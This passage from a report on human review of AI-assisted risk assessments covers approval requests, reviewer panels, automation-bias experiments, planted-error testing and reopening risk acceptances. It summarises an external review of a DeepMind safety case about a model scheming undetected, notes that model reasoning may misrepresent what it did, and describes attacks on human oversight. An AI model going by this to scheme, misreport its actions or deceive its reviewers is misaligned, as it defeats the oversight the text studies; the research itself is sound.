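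IMDA recommends short, clear approval requests that make the risk plain, because reviewers may struggle to understand long logs. CodeBuddy, for instance, describes a complicated database command as a backup that will not change the original data. For a simple action, the reviewer can approve or reject. For a complicated plan, it may be better to let the reviewer edit the plan first. For a high-risk action, the organisation can require a written justification before the reviewer approves or rejects it.

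The explanation comes from the system under review, and IMDA warns that a model's written reasoning may not faithfully explain what the model did. Badagi and colleagues add that an agent can reach a correct answer by an incorrect route, which gives little assurance that it will be right next time. For a severe finding, the reviewer therefore needs links to the original test results as well as the summary, and enough time to read them.

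### Bloomfield's two documents and "designed friction"

A complete record does not guarantee that the person who signs it understands the risk, so Bloomfield proposes two documents to make that understanding visible. The documents involve at least two people: an expert who prepares the justification and a decision-maker who judges whether it is sufficient.

The first document, the Understanding Basis, is a structured argument that people understand enough to make a particular decision. Its claims are about what people know rather than about the system, as they would be in a safety case. If hospital A were deciding whether to buy the extra check, the top claim might be that the manager and her advisers understand missed findings well enough to choose. The supporting argument would cite the hospital's records, list the simplifications and explain why they don't undermine the decision. For example,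 treating every late diagnosis as equally serious might be good enough for comparing two suppliers but not for deciding how much avoiding a harm is worth. The argument would also cover the remaining doubts and the kind of event that would show the whole account to be wrong.

In the second document, the Personal Understanding Statement, an individual decision-maker explains, with evidence, how the system behaves in its setting, what supports and what contradicts the case, which doubts remain, and how she would revise her view. Bloomfield also wants reviewers to explore any uneasy feeling that something doesn't fit, since it may point to an assumption nobody has examined. Hospital A's manager might write that she relies on a 90 per cent catch rate from only 40 cases, that she is uneasy because none of those cases came from a holiday weekend, and that she would reconsider if staff missed two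 urgent findings in a month.

Bloomfield would add "designed friction" to the Understanding Basis, meaning deliberate pauses and prompts that make reviewers question the reasoning instead of passively accepting it. For example, a review screen could hide the tool's rating until the reviewer has entered her own, or prompt her to name the assumption that would change the result most if it were false.

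Friction takes up the time that IMDA's short requests are meant to save. If it added 15 minutes to each of the company's 60 severe findings, it would take 15 hours a month, but only 10 hours remain after the mandatory reviews. The company would have to give up its random sample and still find five more hours. It might do better to reserve the full procedure for decisions that cover many cases, such as accepting a new version of the scan program, and use a single prompt for individual findings.

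Nobody has yet tested whether the documents or the friction improve decisions. Bloomfield calls the work preliminary, plans trials that would examine the burdens as well as the benefits, and says that the relationship between the Understanding Basis and the safety case needs more work. The idea could fail by producing another fluent document that nobody understands, for example if a busy manager asked a language model to write her statement or copied last year's.

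### Dividing the work with a language model

A reviewer can also work with a language model from the start. *A Human-LLM Teaming Framework for Privacy Risk Analysis* (De and Imine, 2026) describes this arrangement for PRIAM, an established method of analysing privacy risks. Its example is an imagined welfare scheme that pays women in India's digital currency, which could record what each woman buys, where and when.

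The work goes back and forth between the model and an expert:

1. The model reads the scheme's documents and drafts a list of the personal data involved, with a rating for how sensitive each type is.
2. The expert checks the list against the evidence and sends back questions. In the example, she asks why the model rated transaction data as highly sensitive, and asks it to separate single purchases from a person's full history.
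3. The model gives its reasons, adds the history as a new category, and reports that the documents do not establish how long anyone keeps the data.
4. The model combines weaknesses, the people who might exploit them and the resulting harms into diagrams called harm trees. The expert judges whether each branch is plausible and looks for missing ones.
5. The model proposes scores for likelihood and severity and calculates the risk. The expert challenges the scores and makes the final judgement.

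The third step may be the most useful for residual risk, because an admitted gap can go into the record as an unresolved doubt. De and Imine expect the team to do far better than either member alone, but they illustrate only the handling of data categories and do not compare the team with an expert or a model working separately.

The order of the steps is also open to question, because an expert who starts from the model's list may overlook whatever it omits, as Siddique warned. In *HARNESS*, Das, Wiggins and colleagues (2025) found such omissions in a tool for US Department of Energy laboratories. The tool searches about 65,000 safety documents for past incidents that resemble a planned job, then drafts a hazard report for experts to refine. GPT-4 graded 20 reports and gave them an average of 5 out of 5 for accuracy but 3 for completeness and 3 for relevance to the job, because they missed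 some risks specific to the site. The researchers had not yet measured how far experts agreed with the reports.

An expert could avoid some of this problem by spending ten minutes on her own list of hazards before she opens the model's draft. She could then compare the draft with her list, and the model could still do most of the searching and writing.

### Rating separately before discussing

Some findings need several reviewers, for instance because they raise a new hazard or depend on a disputed value. A panel works best when its members write down their own ratings and reasons before comparing them. If a senior doctor opens the meeting by calling a risk "minor", her colleagues may adjust their views before stating them.

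Two researchers separately screened papers for the review of 44 studies on machine-learning systems, using the same written criteria. When they assessed 455 full papers, their agreement beyond chance was only 0.28 out of 1. They settled the conflicts through discussion. If they had read the papers together, they might never have discovered how differently they understood the criteria.

Averaging reviewers' ratings would hide the reasons they disagree. Suppose three reviewers rate the severity of a hazard 2, 2 and 4 out of 5. The average is 2.7, but the reviewer who chose 4 may know that some patients take blood thinners, which would make a bleed far more dangerous. The panel should discuss that fact and then rate again. If the reviewers still disagree, the risk owner decides, and the record should include the dissenting view.

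A panel of three people who each spend 30 minutes alone and another 30 minutes together uses three hours per finding, so the company's 80 hours would cover only 26 findings. Panels make more sense for setting the escalation rules and settling the hardest cases than for checking routine findings.

### External review of Google DeepMind's safety case

People inside an organisation may share its assumptions and its interest in a favourable answer. Outsiders need time to learn how a system works, so external review is most useful for large decisions, such as whether to deploy a system that could cause severe harm.

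Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues tried this on a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. In it, DeepMind argues that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, because that would require both the stealth of a highly skilled person and a basic awareness of its own situation. DeepMind's tests suggested that the model lacked both abilities, and lacking either would be enough for the argument.

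Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, or about four person-months. At eight hours a day, that is roughly 620 hours, nearly eight months of the scan company's reviewing time. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts. The team then divided up the work, checked the logic and the evidence, looked for ways the model could cause harm, and built three arguments against the case. Together, the early lists contained many of the doubts that the later analysis developed. When the reviewers returned to the lists at the end, they found a few points they had not followed up, such as the possibility that a model could scheme only partially.

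Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues advise reviewers to consider forming their own view of the residual risk before they read the developer's. Suppose an outside reviewer of the scan program knows that hospital B leaves some scans until after the weekend, and estimates three harms a year. If she then reads a supplier's estimate of 0.4, the gap will prompt her to ask where the supplier got its catch rate. If she had read the supplier's estimate first, she might have looked only for small corrections to it.

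The reviewers found that the safety case did not define "severe harm", so they adopted their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. The safety case also did not make clear whether "internal deployment" meant use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees. The reviewers judged that the tests moderately supported the claim that the model performed poorly on the tested tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. They also disputed that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, for example, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers without any concealment.

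DeepMind had itself listed several defeaters and called them important, but still expected the case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that DeepMind had accepted the remaining risks. They found no estimate of how large those risks were and no explanation of why they were acceptable, and concluded that nobody could properly accept them on that basis.

Such doubts are hard to quantify. The reviewers declined to estimate numerically how strongly DeepMind's tests supported its claims, partly because the necessary probabilities were too subjective. But a developer can still explain in words what would happen if a defeater were true, what protection would remain, who accepted the risk and why.

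The review has limits as evidence about DeepMind. The reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the safety case in a release decision or meant it only as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for a release. DeepMind clarified its main claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft, but the reviewers did not see any internal hazard analysis that may exist. They also set out to show that the system was unsafe, to counter the developer's likely bias, and they used a method that Bloomfield helped to create. Another team using a different method might have ranked the problems differently.

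Closer contact with DeepMind could also have saved the reviewers time. Much of their effort went into working out hazards and describing the system, because the published case did neither. They suggest that with a quicker exchange, they could have rejected the case early and asked DeepMind for the missing documents before continuing. If those documents are confidential, they recommend that developers state that the evidence exists, explain its role in the argument and, if possible, show it to trusted reviewers under controlled access.

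## Testing the human review and reopening old decisions

An organisation can name a risk owner, write escalation rules and pay for reviewers without knowing whether those reviewers would notice a wrong finding. The most direct test is to give reviewers some wrong findings and count how many they catch. Researchers have done this with doctors and programmers, who often missed the errors.

### How review fails

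*Trusting the Tool* (2026) defines two kinds of error that automation bias can produce. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. In an error of omission, she misses a problem because the tool did not flag it. A reviewer at the scan company would commit the first if she accepted a likelihood rating that was too low, and the second if she overlooked a hazard missing from the tool's list. Omissions are harder to prevent because nothing on the screen prompts her to look for the missing hazard.

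Fatigue and boredom make this worse. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that people watching for rare signals detect a smaller share of them as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. A better tool can therefore make its reviewers less alert. A team that reviews 160 findings a month gets about three wrong ones a month if the tool's error rate is one in 50, but only about one every three months if the rate improves to one in 500.

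People are also less likely to correct mistakes when doing so takes extra work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that found this effect among 2,784 people checking labels that an AI system had supposedly suggested. Reviewers may likewise reject less often if approval takes one click and rejection takes a page of text.

Time pressure can make mistakes larger without making them more frequent. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, with 25 per cent as the threshold. In 38 of 560 assessments with AI support (7 per cent), wrong advice moved an expert from the correct side of the threshold to the wrong side. The rate was about the same under time pressure, but the experts' estimates were further from the truth.

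The evidence that reviewers lose skill is weaker. Warnings about medical trainees who rely on language models come largely from viewpoint and survey papers, as *Large language models in emergency medicine education* acknowledges. Showing a real loss would require studies that follow the same people for years.

Active reviewers sometimes provide no protection against the error that matters. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own account of the study, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

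### Experiments with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes the largest effect, which comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. These figures compare wrong suggestions with correct ones, so they do not show how much worse the readers did than they would have done alone.

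Training people to use AI does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that included checking AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9 per cent for the others, and the adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, it averaged about 28 points per case. About 70 per cent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the course helped.

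A warning beside each recommendation may help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors saw six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on the average rating from three models of different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. The trial cannot separate the effect of the light from that of the benchmark figure. The light would also stay green if all three models made the same mistake.

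Checking a coding agent's work is closer to checking a technical safety document. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic programming skills six short tasks each. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of 71 such defects (39 per cent). In 34 of the 43 failures, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a reviewer's confidence is poor evidence that a review worked.

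A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. These numbers are small, though the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. Participants also improved after seeing their results, from catching 10 of 36 defects in the first half of the session to 18 of 35 in the second. The feedback may have helped, or they may have become used to the tasks.

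Other evidence suggests that people do not always defer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The experiment did not test errors of omission. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that several studies reporting automation bias had used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. Studies of experts doing something like their real job found much weaker evidence of the bias or none.

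Laboratory figures may therefore overstate the problem for professionals who must answer for the result. But many of the professional radiologists in Dratsch's study still followed wrong suggestions when reading mammograms. The experiments also used far more errors than a good tool would make. In the medical experiments, 30 to 50 per cent of the recommendations were wrong. Real reviewers see fewer errors, but may be less alert when one appears.

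### Whether people and AI do better together

These experiments measure what happens when the AI is wrong. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pools the results of over 100 experiments to test whether a person and an AI system together do better, over all cases, than either would alone. The combinations did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, with a Hedges' g (the difference between two groups in standard deviations) of −0.23 and a plausible range of −0.39 to −0.07. They did better than people working alone, with a Hedges' g of 0.64.

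*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports from the same analysis that combining the person and the AI gained 0.46 when the person was better at the task and lost 0.54 when the AI was better. A plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can tell when to ignore the AI's advice, while people who are worse than the AI often overrule it when it is right.

Later work qualifies the average from the 2024 analysis. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, and that human-AI combinations lost performance when making decisions but gained when creating content. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* of 420 papers, all on generative AI. Combinations again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, combinations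 fell 0.35 short of the better of the person or the AI working alone. Results were better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although this does not prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. The experiments also varied so much that the average is a poor guide to any one workplace. The analysis is further limited for judging residual risk, because most organisations cannot know in advance whether the person or the tool is better, and average performance does not show how often both miss something that could kill a patient.

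The findings are still a good reason not to assume that adding a reviewer helps. If the scan company's tool rated severity better than its reviewers did, letting them change ratings freely could make the ratings worse. But the same reviewers might be good at spotting hazards the tool missed. The company could let any reviewer add a hazard, but require a second person to agree before anyone deletes a severe one.

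### The missing experiment with safety engineers

No published experiment seems to have planted errors in a machine-made hazard analysis and counted how many of them safety engineers caught. The nearest studies ask engineers to judge the machine's work. For example, *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) aimed to measure how many of a model's unsafe commands and accident scenarios an engineer would select as valid. This tests the model and treats the engineer's choice as the right answer.

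Siddique cites a study in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe commands that ChatGPT-4 proposed. That count leaves out any errors the experts overlooked. He calls for controlled experiments in which safety engineers work with AI in different ways and researchers measure what the engineers discover independently.

Until somebody tests engineers directly, the programming experiment is probably the best guide. A missing hazard resembles a hidden defect because nothing alerts the reviewer to either. Engineers may do worse than the programmers did, because they cannot test a hazard list by running it with new inputs. But they may do better, because they have more time, colleagues to consult and a professional duty to get it right. The other experiments give reason to expect a substantial number of misses, but an organisation that needs a miss rate for its own safety case has to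 measure it.

### When a second check adds little

Suppose a system has 1,000 serious risks, the tool misses 5 per cent of them, and the reviewer would miss 10 per cent. If their errors are independent, the reviewer will miss about 5 of the 50 risks that the tool missed. But the tool may miss risks that are hard for anybody to see. If the reviewer misses 60 per cent of those 50 risks, 30 will go undetected, which is six times as many.

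| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Risks the tool misses | 50 | 50 |
| Of those, risks the reviewer also misses | 5 | 30 |
| Risks the tool finds but the reviewer would miss | 95 | 70 |
| Reviewer's overall miss rate | 10% | 10% |

The reviewer's overall miss rate is the same in both columns, so a test of her general ability would not reveal the difference. The company has to test her on the risks that the tool missed.

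A reviewer can also remove real risks from the list. If she found 20 of the 50 risks the tool missed but wrongly rejected 20 that it had found, 50 risks would still get through, as many as without her. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure how often the person and the AI both fail, reasoning that harm gets through only when both miss the same hazard. This reasoning holds only if neither can overrule the other's correct findings.

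A tool can cause a reviewer to miss a problem. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites earlier research in which wrong computer prompts made readers miss cancers that they had found unaided. Separate tests of the tool and the reader would not count these misses.

A second tool from another supplier can catch some of the errors the first one misses. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested several AI models and two commercial review tools on them. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, but all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that no system caught were all deletions of information rather than inserted mistakes. Seven cases are too few for a firm conclusion, and Litvak did not count false alarms. But in a safety case, a deleted passage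 could be the only mention of a hazard, so adding more tools of the same kind may not catch the most serious errors.

The order of the work may matter as well. Siddique models an engineer who would find 85 per cent of hazards alone, and a tool that finds 65 per cent. He assumes that an engineer who starts from the tool's list keeps only 16.8 per cent of her ability to find what it omits, and that managers cut her time by 40 per cent because the tool is fast. The share that they find together is:

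0.65 + 0.35 × 0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85 = 0.68

That is less than she would find alone. If she makes her own list first and then asks the tool for gaps, Siddique's formula gives 90 per cent.

The inputs are illustrative, and the 90 per cent assumes that she keeps all her usual time. If managers cut her time by 40 per cent in that arrangement too, the formula gives only about 67 per cent. If she keeps all her time in both arrangements, it gives 90 per cent for making her own list first and 70 per cent for starting from the tool's list. In this model, the large advantage of making her own list first disappears if she doesn't have time to do it properly.

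### Four tests of a review

Planting errors is the clearest test of a human review, because the organisation knows what the reviewer should find. Someone at the scan company could change a likelihood rating, attach the wrong test report or delete a known hazard, then see whether the reviewer notices. That person must keep a list of the errors and correct them all before the findings affect a product.

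Planted errors need checking before they are used to test reviewers. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) changed 34 of an AI system's scores for teaching videos, but discarded eight of the changes because the new score might not be clearly wrong or the video alone might not show the error. Twelve people with teaching experience then rated how far they agreed with the system. Given a random planted error and a random correct score, they would agree less with the planted error about 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Each planted score was at least two points off on a five-point scale, and the researchers had warned the raters that the system could be wrong, so smaller errors in routine work would probably be harder to notice.

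A reviewer can also do well on a planted-error test by being too suspicious, since rejecting everything catches every error. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024), which proposes testing people with deliberately flawed AI assistance, warns that those tested may over-correct and begin to ignore good advice. The company should therefore count the correct findings that reviewers reject as well as the errors they catch.

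In blind re-rating, a second person rates a finding without seeing the tool's rating or the first reviewer's decision. If reviewers agree with the tool on 98 per cent of findings when they can see its rating, but on only 80 per cent when they can't, the rating is probably influencing them. The gap doesn't show who is right, because experts often disagree with one another, and two people who read the same incomplete test report may agree on the wrong answer.

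Blind checks should include cases that the tool marks as safe. *SecDrift* (2026) used two automatic scanners to look for security flaws in AI-written programs, and the scanners found nothing for six types of flaw. Two researchers then independently examined 90 of these programs by hand, 15 for each type. For one type, which lets an attacker run code in another person's browser, 14 of the 15 programs were vulnerable. Checking only what the scanners flagged would have revealed false alarms but none of these misses.

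Removing the tool for some cases tests whether reviewers can still do the work themselves. A hospital that already uses a program to flag bleeds on scans should run this test on old scans, because withholding a warning could harm a patient. If radiologists working without the program find fewer bleeds each year, they may be losing skill. But people who know the tool is off may concentrate harder than usual, so a good result is only weak evidence that they check its output closely on an ordinary day.

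The easiest measure to collect is the share of decisions that reviewers change, because the system already records it, but it is also easy to misread. If reviewers change 2 per cent of findings, the tool may be right 98 per cent of the time or the reviewers may not be reading the findings. A high share can mislead too. In an earlier summary of the hiring and lending experiment, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues reported that participants followed the AI's advice in 55 per cent of cases whether or not it was biased. A manager might take the 45 per cent of cases where people departed from the advice as a sign of careful review, although these departures gave no protection against the bias.

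Whether reviewers' changes correct or create mistakes matters more than how many changes they make. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, the experts moved across the threshold to match the AI 67 times. This corrected a mistake in 29 cases and created one in the other 38.

### How many errors to plant

A perfect score on a small test proves less than it seems to. If reviewers catch all 30 planted errors, the formula for trials without a failure gives an upper bound on their miss rate, at 95 per cent confidence, of:

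1 − 0.05^(1/30) = 9.5%

They could therefore still miss almost one error in ten. To show a miss rate below 1 per cent, they would have to catch all the errors in a test of 299. If they missed one, the test would need 473 errors to support the same claim. If they caught 27 of 30, the upper bound on their miss rate would be about 24 per cent.

At 30 minutes each, 299 planted findings would take the scan company about 150 hours, nearly two months of its reviewers' time. It could instead plant ten a month and halve its random sample to free the time. After six months without a miss, the upper bound on the miss rate would be just under 5 per cent. Reaching 299 would take two and a half years. By then the company would probably have changed the tool and some of the reviewers, so the early results might no longer apply.

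The calculation assumes that the planted errors are independent and resemble real ones. Thirty copies of the same mistake are closer to one trial than to 30. In the programming experiment, participants fixed the hidden defect 75 per cent of the time in one task and 8 per cent in another, so a test built from only one of these tasks would have produced a very different estimate of how often the same people fix defects. To measure how many of the tool's omissions its reviewers catch, a company has to plant omissions, for instance by deleting from the tool's list some hazards that earlier accidents revealed.

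Pooling reviewers' results can also hide a weak reviewer. If three people each catch all ten of their planted errors, the upper bound on the miss rate is 9.5 per cent for the group but 26 per cent for any one of them. Reviewers may also stay more alert during the test if they see errors more often than in normal work. Spreading the planted errors over many months reduces this effect, but the test takes longer.

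### Written controls and working controls

A policy that requires a person to review every severe finding does not show that anyone does it properly. An article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, distinguishes the stated control, the mechanism that carries it out, and the evidence that the mechanism operated. Auditors have long made similar distinctions. The article lists eight things to check: what triggers the control, who performs it, what information and authority they have, when they act, what record they leave, what happens if they object, and how the organisation learns from the result.

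Suppose the scan company's log shows 60 severe findings last month and 60 approvals. The log doesn't show whether anyone reviewed the findings before approving them. An auditor could choose ten of the findings and check whether the reviewer opened the test report and whether she approved the finding before the software went out. The auditor could also check whether anyone had ever delayed a release because of an objection, and try to release a test version without approval to see whether the pipeline blocks it.

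The assurance tool can also undermine the evidence. Tetteh and colleagues analysed the hazards of tools like their own and identified unlogged model calls, documents that came from different model versions without warning, and reports issued with unresolved errors. When versions are mixed, a reviewer might approve a hazard list from one version using test results from another.

Attackers may also target the review itself, according to *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a paper partly from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security. A reviewer needs accurate information, the power to intervene, control over her own actions and the right motives, and an attacker could try to weaken any of these. False or missing information is particularly dangerous because the reviewer may follow every step correctly and still reach the wrong decision. General defences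 include protecting the data on its way to her, keeping records that the system under review cannot alter, training reviewers and staging simulated attacks.

### When to reopen an acceptance

A bad test result affects past decisions as well as future ones. Suppose a risk owner accepted a system because she believed that the tool and the reviewer together missed 0.5 per cent of serious risks. If planted omissions show that the figure is nearer 3 per cent, she underestimated the risk she was accepting and has to decide again.

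Other changes can invalidate an acceptance even when the review works well. For the hospitals' scan program, they might be:

| What has changed | Example | What to check again |
|---|---|---|
| The model | The supplier installs a new version | The program's miss rate |
| The use | The hospital begins scanning children | The severity of a miss, and the limit |
| The surroundings | Low-priority scans now wait over the weekend | The share of misses that staff catch in time |
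| The evidence | A planted-error test goes badly | How much credit the review deserves |
| The incident record | Two patients suffer harm in one year | The whole estimate |
| The date | The acceptance reaches its time limit | Whether every assumption still holds |

Changes in how people behave may leave no record, whereas changes to software usually do. Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, warn that assumptions about how people work with automation can fail once a system is in use. Radiologists who read every scan carefully in the first month may be skimming the "routine" ones a year later. Post and colleagues propose repeating the assessment on a schedule and watching for signs that it needs revising sooner.

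Small changes can add up without any one of them seeming important. If each of five updates raises the program's miss rate by 10 per cent, the final rate is 61 per cent above the original. A hospital that compares each version only with the one before it might never reopen the decision. It should compare each version with the one the risk owner accepted.

The expected rate of harm can help to set the number of incidents that triggers a review. Hospital A accepted an expected 0.4 harms a year. If that estimate is right and harms occur independently, the chance of two or more in a year is about 6 per cent, so a trigger of two would cause a needless review about once every 16 years. If the true rate had risen to 3 a year, as it might if low-priority scans began to wait over the weekend, the same trigger would detect the increase within a year about 80 per cent of the time. A trigger of three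 would cause fewer needless reviews but would detect the increase within a year only 58 per cent of the time. Both detection figures assume that staff recognise a late diagnosis as harm from the program and report it. Counting the misses that radiologists catch in time as well would give an earlier warning, since hospital A expects four misses a year in total.

A time limit covers changes that nobody noticed. Its length should depend on how quickly the assumptions could fail. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that reviewers ask how long a safety case will remain valid and why. Google DeepMind's case relied on the model lacking certain abilities, some of which make a product more useful, so the developer was probably working to improve them. The paper concludes that such a case should explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid.

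The system can sometimes stay on while a decision is reopened, since the fallback may be worse. The risk owner should record what will happen during a review when she first accepts the risk, such as having a radiologist read every scan on the same day. She should also record which claims depend on which assumptions, so that a new scanner leads to new tests of the images rather than a review of the whole file.

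An acceptance should lapse on its expiry date unless somebody renews it. If the system renews it automatically, or the owner receives 50 renewals on the same afternoon, the time limit doesn't ensure that anyone reconsiders the risk. The hospital could stagger the dates and ask the owner to write down what has changed since her last decision and what evidence she has looked at. If she renews without new evidence, she should record why she thinks the old evidence still applies.
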